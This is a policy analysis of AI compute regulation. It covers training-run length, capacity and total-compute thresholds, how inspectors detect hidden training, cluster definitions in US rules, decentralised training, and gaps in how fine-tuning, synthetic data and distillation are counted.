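Sevilla and colleagues found that the optimal length of a training run was 3.6 years with hardware progress alone, and 6.5 months with software progress and growth in spending included. Progress has been faster since. Epoch AI reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. With software improving threefold a year, the optimal length, T, is about 4.4 months. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses a slightly lower rate for hardware and gets about 4.5 months.

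| Situation | Hardware, per year | Software, per year | Spending, per year | Longest useful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates in the 2022 study | 1.32× | 1.72× | 2.8× | 6.5 months |
| Recent rates | 1.49× | 3× | 3.5× | 4.4 months |
| Recent rates, chips added during the run | 1.35× | 3× | not counted | 8.6 months |
| Speed capped by law | not counted | 3× | not counted | 10.9 months |
| Progress slowed by a treaty | 1.06× | 1.5× | 1.03× | 2.0 years |
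| Treaty that stops all software progress | 1.06× | none | 1.03× | 11.4 years |

The software rate adds more uncertainty than the hardware rate. Its range of twofold to sixfold a year gives a result of about 3.5 to 5.1 months, while Epoch AI's range of 36% to 66% a year for hardware gives about 4.2 to 4.5 months.

The third row comes from a later update of the model, in which Epoch AI left out spending because developers can now add newly bought chips to a run in progress instead of waiting for next year's budget to start. Epoch AI also found that training runs for frontier language models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach the limit of roughly nine months around 2027. The 289-day run in the first table is slightly longer than that limit.

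The limit is looser still for a developer who wants to stay under a capacity trigger. Waiting for cheaper chips or a larger budget doesn't help a developer who can already afford a cluster just below the trigger. The only reason left to wait is better software, so T becomes 1/g_S, or nearly 11 months at the recent rate. In that time, a cluster just below 10^20 operations per second would perform about 1.1 × 10^27 operations, or 11 times the cumulative threshold in the 2023 order.

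A capacity trigger may even encourage long runs. Sevilla and colleagues point out that developers who rent chips have a strong incentive to wait until shortly before their deadline and then use a very large number at once. If a rule restricts large clusters, these developers have to train on fewer chips for longer.

### What changes if a treaty slows progress

The growth rates are in the denominator, so T rises when they fall. Parshall assumes that under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, hardware would improve by 6% a year, software by 50% and spending by 3%. The rates then sum to about 0.49, and the longest useful run is about two years. If the treaty stopped software progress, the sum would be about 0.09 and the run could last more than 11 years. At today's growth rates, completing 10^26 operations in the longest useful run takes about 21,000 H100s at 40% utilisation.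 If that run lasted two years, fewer than 4,000 would be enough.

A treaty that slows software progress makes a violator's best training run longer, but it also makes that run finish later. For example, 16 H100s need five years to perform 10^24 operations. If software improves threefold a year, their owner can reach the same capability in 2.5 years, with far fewer operations, by waiting about 19 months and then training for 11. If software improves by 50% a year, the best plan takes 4.2 years, and with no progress it takes the full five.

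This is one reason Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research as well as hardware. They note that, at the historical rate of improvement, the smallest cluster that inspectors need to watch shrinks by two-thirds every year. A limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years.

The model assumes a developer who wants the best possible result by a deadline, usually because competitors are doing the same. But a developer who only needs an AI model of a certain capability, and has no faster way to get it, may accept a run much longer than the formula's optimum, and that run can still succeed.

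### Breakdowns and memory

Hardware failures can interrupt long training runs, but they should interrupt a small cluster less often because it has fewer chips to fail. The number of failures depends on the number of chips multiplied by the time they run. As an example of such interruptions, Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook of Meta's OPT language model, whose developers could not keep a cluster of 128 machines training for more than a day or two without a failure that needed manual repair.

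A run of 10^26 operations takes about 8,000 H100-years at 40% utilisation, however the developer divides it between chips and time. Parshall estimates that 16 chips need roughly one technician visit a year. The run would therefore need about 500 visits, or 17 a day over 29 days and fewer than two a day over 289 days, so the slower run is, if anything, easier to maintain.

Mistakes and ageing chips are more of a problem. If developers find a bug halfway through and must start again, the fast run loses two weeks and the slow one nearly five months, although both waste the same computation. AI chips typically last only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues. A customer who tried to reach 10^26 operations with the export rule's 758 H100s would probably have to replace the whole cluster at least once.

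Memory also limits a small cluster, because the chips have to hold the model while they train it. The cluster may not have room for a model of the most efficient size. Its owner can train a smaller model on more data instead, but then needs more operations to get an equally good result. The draft treaty uses this limit by capping the memory of an unmonitored cluster at 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Without the cap, an owner could fit the permitted number of chips with far more memory than usual.

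Parshall's estimates suggest that the memory cap is a strong barrier to training runs of 10^27 operations but a weak one to runs of 10^25. Parshall assumes that many 16-chip clusters work together on one model, and compares the number needed to finish within two years with and without the cap. The cap raises that number from 13 to 15 for a run of 10^25 operations, from 131 to 298 for 10^26, and about 26-fold for 10^27.

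### How nuclear inspectors deal with slow diversion

Nuclear inspectors have long faced the same weakness. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its safeguards glossary distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity in a single action, from protracted diversion, in which it removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

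The agency has a separate inspection goal for each. The quantity goal is to confirm that nobody has diverted a significant quantity over the accounting period, usually a year according to the Washington think tank FDD (2017). Inspectors do this by comparing the material that should be in the plant with the material they find. The timeliness goal is to detect an abrupt diversion soon enough, so inspectors make additional checks during the year.

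How quickly inspectors need to detect a diversion depends on the material. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, plutonium in spent reactor fuel in one to three months, and low-enriched uranium in 3 to 12 months. Inspectors should be able to detect a diversion in roughly the same time, according to an earlier edition of the IAEA's glossary quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

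A capacity trigger on its own is like a rule against removing 8 kg of plutonium at once, with no annual stocktaking. Someone who took 160 grams a week would never break the rule but would have 8 kg, a significant quantity, within a year. A total-compute trigger corresponds to the quantity goal. FDD reports that the IAEA gave more weight to that goal than to timeliness when it evaluated its own results for 2000.

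The nuclear rules also suggest how often to inspect a cluster, because the time a cluster needs to reach a prohibited total is much like the time needed to turn material into a weapon. Inspectors who visit once a quarter could miss a 58-day run, but they would visit at least three times during a 289-day run. Smaller clusters therefore need less frequent inspection, provided that inspectors know where those clusters are.

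Even months after plutonium goes missing, inspectors can detect the loss by weighing what is left and comparing it with the accounts. They can't detect past computation this way, because a chip that has trained a prohibited model looks the same as one that has stood idle. A quantity goal for compute therefore depends on records of what the chips did, which have to exist before the inspector arrives.

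Counting compute also has an advantage, because the count for a training run belongs to the model and doesn't reset each year. Under a literal reading of the glossary's definition, a state that diverted 7 kg of plutonium a year for two years would not have diverted a significant quantity in either year. Adding an annual limit on chip-hours to a capacity trigger would bring back the yearly reset, so a drafter who adds one should use it alongside a total for the model.

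### Is a longer run more likely to be caught?

A slow run gives inspectors more time to find it. Suppose they have a 5% chance of detecting a prohibited run in any month, and that each month is independent of the others. The chance of detecting it within n months is:

P = 1 − 0.95^n

If a run has a 5% chance of being detected each month, the cumulative chance is 46% over one year, 71% over two, and 95% over the five years that 16 H100s would need for 10^24 operations.

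These figures depend heavily on the months being independent, which they probably aren't. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a monitor could recognise training from a data centre's electricity use when the operator tried to disguise it. In one result, the monitor detected 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. If each hour had brought an independent 44% chance of detection, it would have caught 97% within six hours. A run's pattern stays much the same from hour to hour, so a disguise that works at first tends to keep working.

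The same could be true over months. If half of all prohibited clusters are too well hidden to ever be found, and the other half each have a 10% chance of discovery each month, the average chance in the first month is still 5%, but only 36% are found within a year and 46% within two. Inspectors can find more by periodically changing their methods, for example by alternating power data with sales records and interviews, so that one successful disguise doesn't protect the whole run.

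A smaller cluster has to run for longer, but it may also be harder to detect in any given month. If a one-year run has a 5% chance of being detected each month, its chance of being detected over the year is 46%. Halving the number of chips doubles the length of the run, so the developer breaks even if the monthly chance falls to about 2.5%. The chance of detection over the two years is 62% if the monthly chance falls only to 4%, and 21% if it falls to 1%.

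Which of these is realistic depends on how inspectors look for the run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) analyses a system in which chips occasionally record a trace of the model they are training, and inspectors check a random sample of chips in each period. When a run uses a small share of the owner's chips, the number to inspect per period is approximately:

s = −ln(1 − P) × M × m / (K × q)

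P is the desired chance of detection, M is the number of chips the owner has, and m is the length of the inspection period in days. K is the number of chip-days the run needs, and q is the chance that a chip used for the run recorded a trace during the period. The length of the run is not in the formula because its two effects cancel out. A run that takes twelve times as long uses a twelfth as many chips, but inspectors draw twelve times as many samples while it lasts.

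Inspectors would need to check about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 operations by an owner of 100,000 chips, whether the run took a month or a year. The full calculation in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* shows that stretching out a run improves the chance of avoiding detection by less than 5%.

Other ways of finding clusters do work less well on small ones. Satellites can readily spot facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, according to Parshall. Roughly 6,000 H100s draw that much with cooling, and a cluster just below that size could still reach 10^26 operations in about 16 months. But some risks of discovery are nearly as high for a small cluster. It still needs a building, an electricity supply and people who know what it is for, and the longer it runs, the more time those people have in which one might talk. Sixteen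 H100s use about as much electricity as 20 American households, and utilities have found much smaller hidden loads.

Detection doesn't have to be certain to deter people. Under a standard result from inspection theory, which Parshall uses, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is less than gain / (gain + penalty). If the penalty equals the gain, that limit is 50%. With a steady 5% chance of detection each month, a one-year run has a 46% chance of being caught and would still be worth the risk, while a two-year run would not. If the penalty were twice the gain, the limit would be 33%, and even the one-year run would not be worth the risk.

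All of this assumes that inspectors look at small clusters. If inspections start only at a certain capacity, an owner can remove a few chips to get below it, which cuts the monthly chance of detection by inspection to zero and makes the run only slightly longer. No natural difference between large and small clusters is as sharp as that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be hard to exempt even data centres with hundreds or low thousands of chips from monitoring, because better algorithms make small amounts of compute more useful and developers can combine several sites. Small clusters are also hard to exempt because they can run for a long time. Random checks below the capacity trigger would remove the sudden drop, and they could be infrequent because the smallest clusters need years to reach a large total.

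## Can hardware be divided among sites to stay under a capacity trigger?

A developer can also make up for a small cluster by using several at once. If n sites of equal capacity R train the same model together, the time they need is:

t = C / (n × R × u × e)

Here e is the share of the work that remains useful when the sites are apart. It would be 1 if distance caused no losses, and it falls if the sites have to wait for each other's data or if the same amount of computation produces less learning. One cluster at a tenth of the 2023 order's capacity threshold would take 289 days to reach 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation. Ten such clusters with no losses would take 29 days, the same as a single cluster at the threshold.

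Whether those ten clusters stay under a capacity trigger depends on whether the rule adds them together. Three US rules have treated this differently.

### What counts as one cluster

Under the 2023 White House order, machines formed a cluster only if they were "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected" by data centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

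"Transitively" means that if machine A is linked to B, and B is linked to C, then A also counts as connected to C. Most machines in a large cluster have no direct cable between them and exchange data through other equipment, so without this word an owner could argue that each machine forms a cluster only with its immediate neighbours. The word extends the cluster to every machine that data can reach over a chain of sufficiently fast links. A slow link can therefore split a cluster in two. If the only link between two halls of a data centre carries 50 Gbit/s, the halls are separate clusters under the order, however fast the network is inside each hall.

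The co-location condition excluded any group of machines spread over two data centres. The order did not define "datacenter", so it was unclear whether neighbouring buildings on one campus counted as a single data centre. A definition based on a shared site or power supply would have settled that.

The same wording had a larger effect in the part of the order on foreign customers of American cloud companies. That part required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained certain large models. Until the department set its own criteria, a model qualified only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster that met the definition. A foreign customer who split a run of more than 10^26 operations between two data centres would have fallen outside the interim criteria. Dropping the cluster condition would have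 closed this gap.

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal in the Federal Register removed the co-location condition, so machines at different sites could count as one cluster. It also raised the network speed condition from over 100 Gbit/s to over 300 Gbit/s, which left out clusters with speeds in between. Suppose an owner has two groups of 60,000 H100s. Each group has a capacity of about 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is below the capacity trigger, so the owner would have to report them only if they counted as one cluster.

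| Link between the two groups | 2023 order | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbit/s, inside one data centre | One cluster | One cluster |
| 200 Gbit/s, inside one data centre | One cluster | Two clusters |
| 400 Gbit/s, between two cities | Two clusters | One cluster, if the link is "data center networking" |
| 200 Gbit/s, between two cities | Two clusters | Two clusters |

The condition in the third row comes from an inconsistency in the proposal. Its introduction refers to machines connected by "networking" of over 300 Gbit/s, but the text of the regulation refers to "data center networking". An owner could argue that a long-distance line between cities is not data centre networking, and accepting that argument would bring back much of the co-location condition. The introduction's wording is better because it isn't limited to data centres. Neither the order nor the proposal specifies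 whether the speed applies to a single connection or to all the connections between two groups of machines combined. A final rule should have used the combined speed.

The export rule of November 2026 instead applies its threshold of 12,000,000 TPP to the computing power that listed companies receive from a single data centre or from "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and does not mention a minimum network speed. If an operator provides a Chinese company with 400 H100s at each of two sites, each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP. If the sites are linked, the total is about 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence.

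According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, this narrows the bureau's 2009 opinion on cloud services, which also exempted grid computing (pooling the capacity of computers in different places).

Defining linked sites by what they do covers slow connections that the two earlier definitions miss, but it may also cover too much, because cloud companies often connect their sites to spread the load and keep backup copies, even if no customer ever trains a model across them. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether the rule might count those sites together, and to consider serving customers from the listed places on separate equipment.

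The definition could also cover too little. Two sites that exchange only model updates are working on one task, but they may not balance workloads or keep copies of each other's data. If a link has to serve all three purposes, these sites might not count as linked. The bureau could fix this by adding that facilities are linked whenever they train the same model.

A customer with contracts at two unrelated companies is harder to deal with, because neither operator knows what the customer rents from the other. The licence requirement depends on what the exporter or operator knows. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it covers "direct or indirect access", which helps if a customer goes through a reseller but not if an operator doesn't know about the second contract. The bureau could require operators to have customers declare their other contracts before providing the service.

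### Why training used to need one site

The speed conditions in the order and the proposal make sense given how developers have traditionally trained large models. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, explain the usual method for combining many chips, called data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. After each batch, every group works out how its copy should change. The groups then average their changes to keep the copies identical, and start the next batch.

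This exchange delays every batch. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, a batch takes four seconds to process and the exchange takes one, so the chips are idle 20% of the time. If the exchange takes 60 seconds over the public internet, the chips work for four seconds in every 64, or 6.25% of the time.

The exchange is slow because models are large. A model with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 gigabytes in 16-bit format. Sending it takes about 4 seconds over a 300 Gbit/s link, 12 seconds over a 100 Gbit/s link, and 19 minutes over a 1 Gbit/s internet connection.

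Sites can exchange changes less often, but their copies of the model then diverge, and simply averaging them produces a worse model. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google researchers introduced in 2023, avoids much of this problem by using two update rules. The first adjusts each site's copy after every batch, as in ordinary training. After up to 500 batches, the sites exchange the changes their copies have accumulated since the last shared version, and the second rule combines them into a new shared version.

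If k is the number of batches between exchanges, s the seconds per batch and c the seconds per exchange, the share of time spent training is:

k × s / (k × s + c)

With the same four-second batches and 60-second exchanges, running 500 batches between exchanges takes 2,000 seconds, so the chips spend 97% of their time training. Other methods exchange changes as often as before but send much less data each time.

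These methods weaken any definition of a cluster based on network speed. Machines can now train a model together over connections far slower than 100 Gbit/s, so the 2024 proposal's higher figure would have excluded more of the hardware that can take part. The "linked data centers" wording suits these methods better because it covers sites that work together over slow connections.

Low-communication methods reduce the data exchanged between full copies of a model, so each site still needs enough memory to hold and train one copy. Developers of very large models also divide each copy among many chips, which have to exchange data while they process a single batch. Kryś and colleagues regard it as an open question whether communication within a copy can be reduced in a similar way.

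Reinforcement learning is easier to divide among sites. The model writes each attempt one token at a time, with a forward pass for every token. According to Kryś and colleagues, there can easily be a thousand forward passes for every backward pass, so the sites need to exchange updates less often. The machines that generate the attempts only have to send back the attempts and their scores, and they need less memory than machines that train the model. A single Apple M3 Ultra computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. As reinforcement learning makes up more of training, more of the work can happen on machines that no speed-based definition would count as part of the cluster.

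### How large have these runs been?

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, in which independent contributors provide the hardware and no central organisation is in charge. No project had fully achieved decentralised training when they wrote in 2025.

The best-documented runs over ordinary internet connections are closer to the second type. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect led the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on chips on several continents that exchanged updates every 38 minutes. Training used about 1 trillion tokens and about 6 × 10^22 operations. Another start-up, Nous Research, trained a model of similar size. Both models did worse on standard tests than others of their size, but Kryś and colleagues are unsure how much the results reflect the method, since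 the developers mainly wanted to show that such runs were possible.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, that took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations to train, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1. Anyone could contribute hardware, and contributors could join or leave during the run. Because they were strangers, the project checked each contribution and rewarded the useful ones. It also compressed the updates heavily and sent them infrequently. On standard tests, the model was broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in one place.

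That result suggests a modest loss of quality, but it doesn't give a value for e, because models of the same size differ in their data and training time, and both affect the scores. To measure the loss directly, researchers would have to train the same model on the same data twice, once at a single site and once over the internet. Kryś and colleagues cite experiments in which DiLoCo did better than ordinary data parallelism in some settings and its results improved as the models grew. This is encouraging for the method, but the experimenters could choose their hardware and conditions, which an open project can't.

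Covenant-72B used far less training compute than the thresholds in the main laws. DeepSeek-V3 used about seven times as much, at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is about 21 times Covenant-72B's total, and the American threshold of 10^26 is more than 200 times that total. The compute used in the largest decentralised run grew roughly fivefold a year between late 2024 and March 2026. At that rate, such runs would reach 10^25 operations in early 2028 and 10^26 in mid-2029, but this forecast is weak because it rests on only two runs. Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute of leading models also grows four- to fivefold a year, so decentralised projects may get no closer to the frontier.

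The project also did not need to divide its hardware to stay under most capacity triggers. A single cluster of 758 H100s, the equivalent of the 2026 export threshold, could perform 4.8 × 10^23 operations in less than three weeks at 40% utilisation. Dividing the hardware for a run of this size would be worthwhile only under the much lower limit of 16 H100s in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because 16 chips would take about 2.4 years.

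Volunteers could in principle assemble more hardware than this. Folding@home, which uses donated computer time to study proteins, had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak and was the first such pool to pass 10^18 operations per second. That is about the nominal speed of 1,000 H100s and a hundredth of the 2023 order's threshold. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying the figure directly to AI training, which is a very different kind of work.

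### Companies with several data centres

The largest AI companies also have a practical reason to train across sites, because a single site may not have enough power and cooling. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs in 2025 needed well above 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Permits for a site of that size are also hard to obtain. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same for Gemini 1.5, but neither company has published the distances between them. Kryś and colleagues also note that the United States has a large amount of unused optical fibre, which could connect sites much further apart.

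Google has also continued to work on low-communication methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint project of Google DeepMind and Google Research. Google can build very large clusters, so its interest in these methods may have nothing to do with staying under a legal threshold.

This makes a co-location condition hard to defend. It leaves out companies that use several sites because no single power supply is large enough, and a regulator can't treat the use of several sites as a sign of evasion. The condition matters less for the largest companies, since many of their data centres individually exceed 10^20 operations per second, than for medium-sized developers, whose combined hardware exceeds the threshold although no single site does.

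### How serious is the gap?

Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for dividing a training run into smaller jobs to avoid government oversight. They conclude that low-communication methods make it much more feasible to run such jobs in parallel across several cloud companies, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try. Cloud companies could look for customers whose machines regularly exchange large amounts of data with machines elsewhere, but each company would see only its own part of the run, so they would need to share information. Kryś and colleagues think work on identity checks for cloud customers and on monitoring their use is progressing too slowly.

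Kryś and colleagues still expect the largest companies to stay ahead. Dividing a training run among sites doesn't reduce the computation it needs, and a company with large data centres can also adopt any improvement in decentralised methods. Advanced chips also remain expensive, with fast memory often accounting for nearly half of their cost. They therefore think export controls on chips will remain relevant, and suggest paying more attention to memory speed and to the connections between chips inside a machine.

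*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic. It calls the assumption that developers train leading models in large, identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile", and warns that governments could lose the ability to physically detect such training within a decade. It also discusses the researcher Mueller's view that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control over distributed computing infrastructure, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best. That would be a strong objection to a rule covering every computer that could contribute to a training run, but it is weaker against a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations, because a run of that size still needs thousands of advanced chips for months, and only a few companies make those chips.

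A 2026 modelling study by Rahman found that hardware divided among sites could exceed existing total-compute thresholds, at a cost that rises steeply with scale. No published run over ordinary internet connections has come close. Modelling such a run also requires assuming that contributors stay, the equipment keeps working and the training method still performs well at a much larger scale than anyone has tried.

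More sites also mean more people who know about the run, more leases and electricity contracts, and more deliveries of chips. If inspectors have an independent 5% chance of finding each site during the run, they have a 40% chance of finding at least one of ten sites and a 92% chance of finding at least one of 50. The chance of finding at least one would be lower if the same disguise protected every site. But the sites have to exchange data and probably bought their chips from the same few suppliers, so finding one would help inspectors find the others.

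Dividing hardware among sites does little to hide a training run if inspectors already know about the chips. The chance that random chip checks catch the run depends on its total chip-days, as it does for a longer run. If separating the sites makes training less efficient, the run needs more chip-days and is more likely to be caught.

Open projects such as Covenant-72B recruit contributors in public, so a regulator can find them without inspecting anything, and they don't show that a secret run would work either. It is harder to decide who has to report. The 2023 order placed that duty on whoever acquired, developed or possessed a cluster, but in an open project each contributor possesses only a few machines. The 2024 proposal counted any group of people "organized in some manner" as a company, which might have covered an American project's organisers, though they might not have possessed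 the hardware either. A rule could instead require whoever coordinates the training to report the combined capacity. That would work as long as such projects have a coordinator, but Kryś and colleagues report that some developers are trying to remove that role.

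## How can a total-compute trigger be avoided through the way compute is counted?

Running a cluster slowly or splitting a run among several sites doesn't help a developer stay under a total-compute trigger, because the training still takes at least as many operations. To get an equally capable model with a lower counted total, the developer has to rely on work that the rule leaves out. Which work is left out depends on how the rule defines training compute, and the main laws define it differently.

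### What each rule counts

The 2023 White House order did not mention fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to particular tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) conclude in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that it was unclear whether fine-tuning counted. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) explicitly counts the original training run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer.

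Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

| US rule | Does the fine-tuning count? | Is the model above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Not stated | Unclear |
| Commerce proposal of 2024 (never final) | Only if both stages are one training run | Depends on that reading |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Only if the original model was already above 10^26 | No |
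| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Definition similar to California's | Probably yes |

In *California's SB 53*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, also reads the California law as adding the compute from the two stages together. Under the vetoed SB 1047, fine-tuning would have created a new covered model only if the original was already covered and the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. This developer could therefore have gone 10% past the threshold without the bill applying.

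The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so the same model would cross it long before any fine-tuning. A model trained with a tenth of the compute, using 9 × 10^24 operations for training and 2 × 10^24 for fine-tuning, would cross it during fine-tuning, because the AI Act counts the "cumulative" amount. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should generally count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

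| Computation | Included in the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Anything that directly updates the model's parameters, such as pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic (AI-written) training data that is not public | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into the new model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
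| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models, which score outputs during reinforcement learning | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute used to generate all 100, because the selection depended on all of them.

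A developer can't reset the count by releasing a new version, either. The Commission treats everything from the start of the large pre-training run as one model, as long as the provider or someone working on its behalf does the later development. Suppose a company releases a model at 8 × 10^24 operations and uses another 5 × 10^23 each month to improve it. The total passes 10^25 in the fifth month, and the company then has to notify the Commission.

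The company might dispute this. The Act's preamble describes the cumulative amount as covering activities meant to improve the model "prior to deployment", which could exclude updates after release. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Lawmakers could settle the point by including training after release in the text of Article 51.

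The exception for public synthetic data also leaves a gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations. One trillion of those tokens are the best tenth of 10 trillion generated by a larger model with 400 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating the 10 trillion took 8 × 10^24 operations. The counted total is 1.43 × 10^25 if the developer keeps the data private, but only 6.3 × 10^24 if it publishes the data first.

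The Commission made the exception because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. That is a good reason to exempt data a developer finds online, but not data it made itself. The rules could require providers to count any data they generated or commissioned, published or not. The gap is probably small in practice, since few companies would give competitors a costly dataset just to lower their compute total. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, so the count is more open to dispute in California.

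A provider can also exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations without reporting it, because estimates may be off by up to 30%. One that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 may have used up to 1.04 × 10^25. The Commission could require a notice whenever the upper end of the estimate passes the threshold, which would happen at a reported figure of about 7.7 × 10^24.

### Fine-tuning

Pre-training and fine-tuning use the same basic operations but differ in the amount of training and the kind of data. A company could therefore take a model that is just below a threshold, continue training it on general data and call this fine-tuning. If the rule counts only the original run, the resulting model would not be covered, even if its total training compute exceeded the threshold.

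Pistillo and Villalobos, however, propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, either in one round or added up over several. They would leave out the rest because fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, and regulators could not keep track of all of it. In December 2024 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama.

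They derive this figure from a 2022 study of scaling laws known as *Chinchilla*, using a relationship in which loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.15). The loss varies by about 1% by chance, so they look for a fall of 2% to be reasonably sure that the model has improved. The compute then has to grow by a factor of:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up. In the example above, the fine-tuning is 22% of the original compute and would count. If the developer had used 1.2 × 10^25 operations (13%), it would not count, although the total would still be 1.02 × 10^26.

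The proposal affects fewer models than Pistillo and Villalobos suggest. They write that it would cover models originally trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, but such a model would need another 8.5 × 10^25 to reach the US threshold, more than five times its original training compute. If fine-tuning adds just over 15% to the original compute, a model reaches the threshold only if its original training used at least about 8.7 × 10^25 operations.

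A more serious weakness is that the derivation measures the effect of additional general training, while fine-tuning normally uses carefully chosen data, which can improve a model much more per operation. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that greatly improved a model's performance on practical tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), by lawyers writing in Technology's Legal Edge, reports that institutions have fine-tuned open models with fairly small datasets and quickly changed what the models could do. The 15% line is a reasonable test for disguised pre-training, but a model fine-tuned with less compute can still have gained dangerous abilities, and regulators would have to test for those abilities directly.

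In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They saw no empirical basis for including other compute, because scaling laws describe the effect of pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the highest figure they knew of was about 14%, excluding a small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so counting fine-tuning would mean recalculating the total each time. But Heim and Koessler accepted that improvements after pre-training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

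Reinforcement learning has since become a larger part of training, which weakens the argument that the compute used after pre-training is small and makes the details of the count more important. For example, a model with 200 billion active parameters might be pre-trained on 40 trillion tokens, using 4.8 × 10^25 operations, and then generate and learn from 30 trillion tokens in reinforcement learning.

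| What the rule counts in reinforcement learning | Operations per parameter for each token | Total for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning only | 6 | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| Learning and generating the attempts | 8 | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| Learning, generating and running a reference copy | 10 | 1.08 × 10^26 |

The model is above the US threshold only on the broadest count. If the developer generates ten attempts for each one the model learns from, counting only the learning captures 6 of every 26 operations. The Commission avoids most of this undercount by including discarded samples. It excludes the training of reward models but does not mention the compute used to run them or a reference copy. SB 53 includes computing for reinforcement learning, which most naturally covers all three rows. A sentence in either text could confirm that every operation during reinforcement learning counts.

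Counting all training compute, as SB 53 does, seems better than a 15% line now that the later stages of training can be so large. Pistillo and Villalobos object that a full count includes training that makes a model safer or better at following instructions, so a developer near the threshold might skip some of it. But if that training is around 1% of the total, this would affect only models within about 1% of the threshold. An exemption for safety training would be harder to apply, because developers would have a reason to claim that as much of their training as possible was for safety.

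### Learning from an existing model

A new model can also learn from an existing one. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually larger. Pistillo and Villalobos discuss two related techniques from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained agent demonstrates a task to a new agent, which may outperform it. Reincarnation reuses earlier agents to avoid training from scratch. They estimate that all three techniques can save up to about 90% of the compute.

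The evidence for a tenfold saving in compute is mixed. Some of it compares model sizes: TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, the early language model BERT, and DistilBERT is 40% smaller than BERT. These figures don't show how much the teacher contributed, because a small model trained without one would also need little compute. In a comparison at equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Kickstarted agents matched ordinary ones in about a tenth of the training steps. Reincarnated agents needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match an earlier agent, but only two to five times less to surpass it. A developer trying to produce the best model available should therefore expect less than a tenfold saving.

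Distillation lowers the counted total because the EU guidelines leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. They do count the compute the teacher uses to generate the student model's training data, unless that data is public. A company could therefore train a teacher above the threshold, keep it in-house and sell only a student that is below the threshold.

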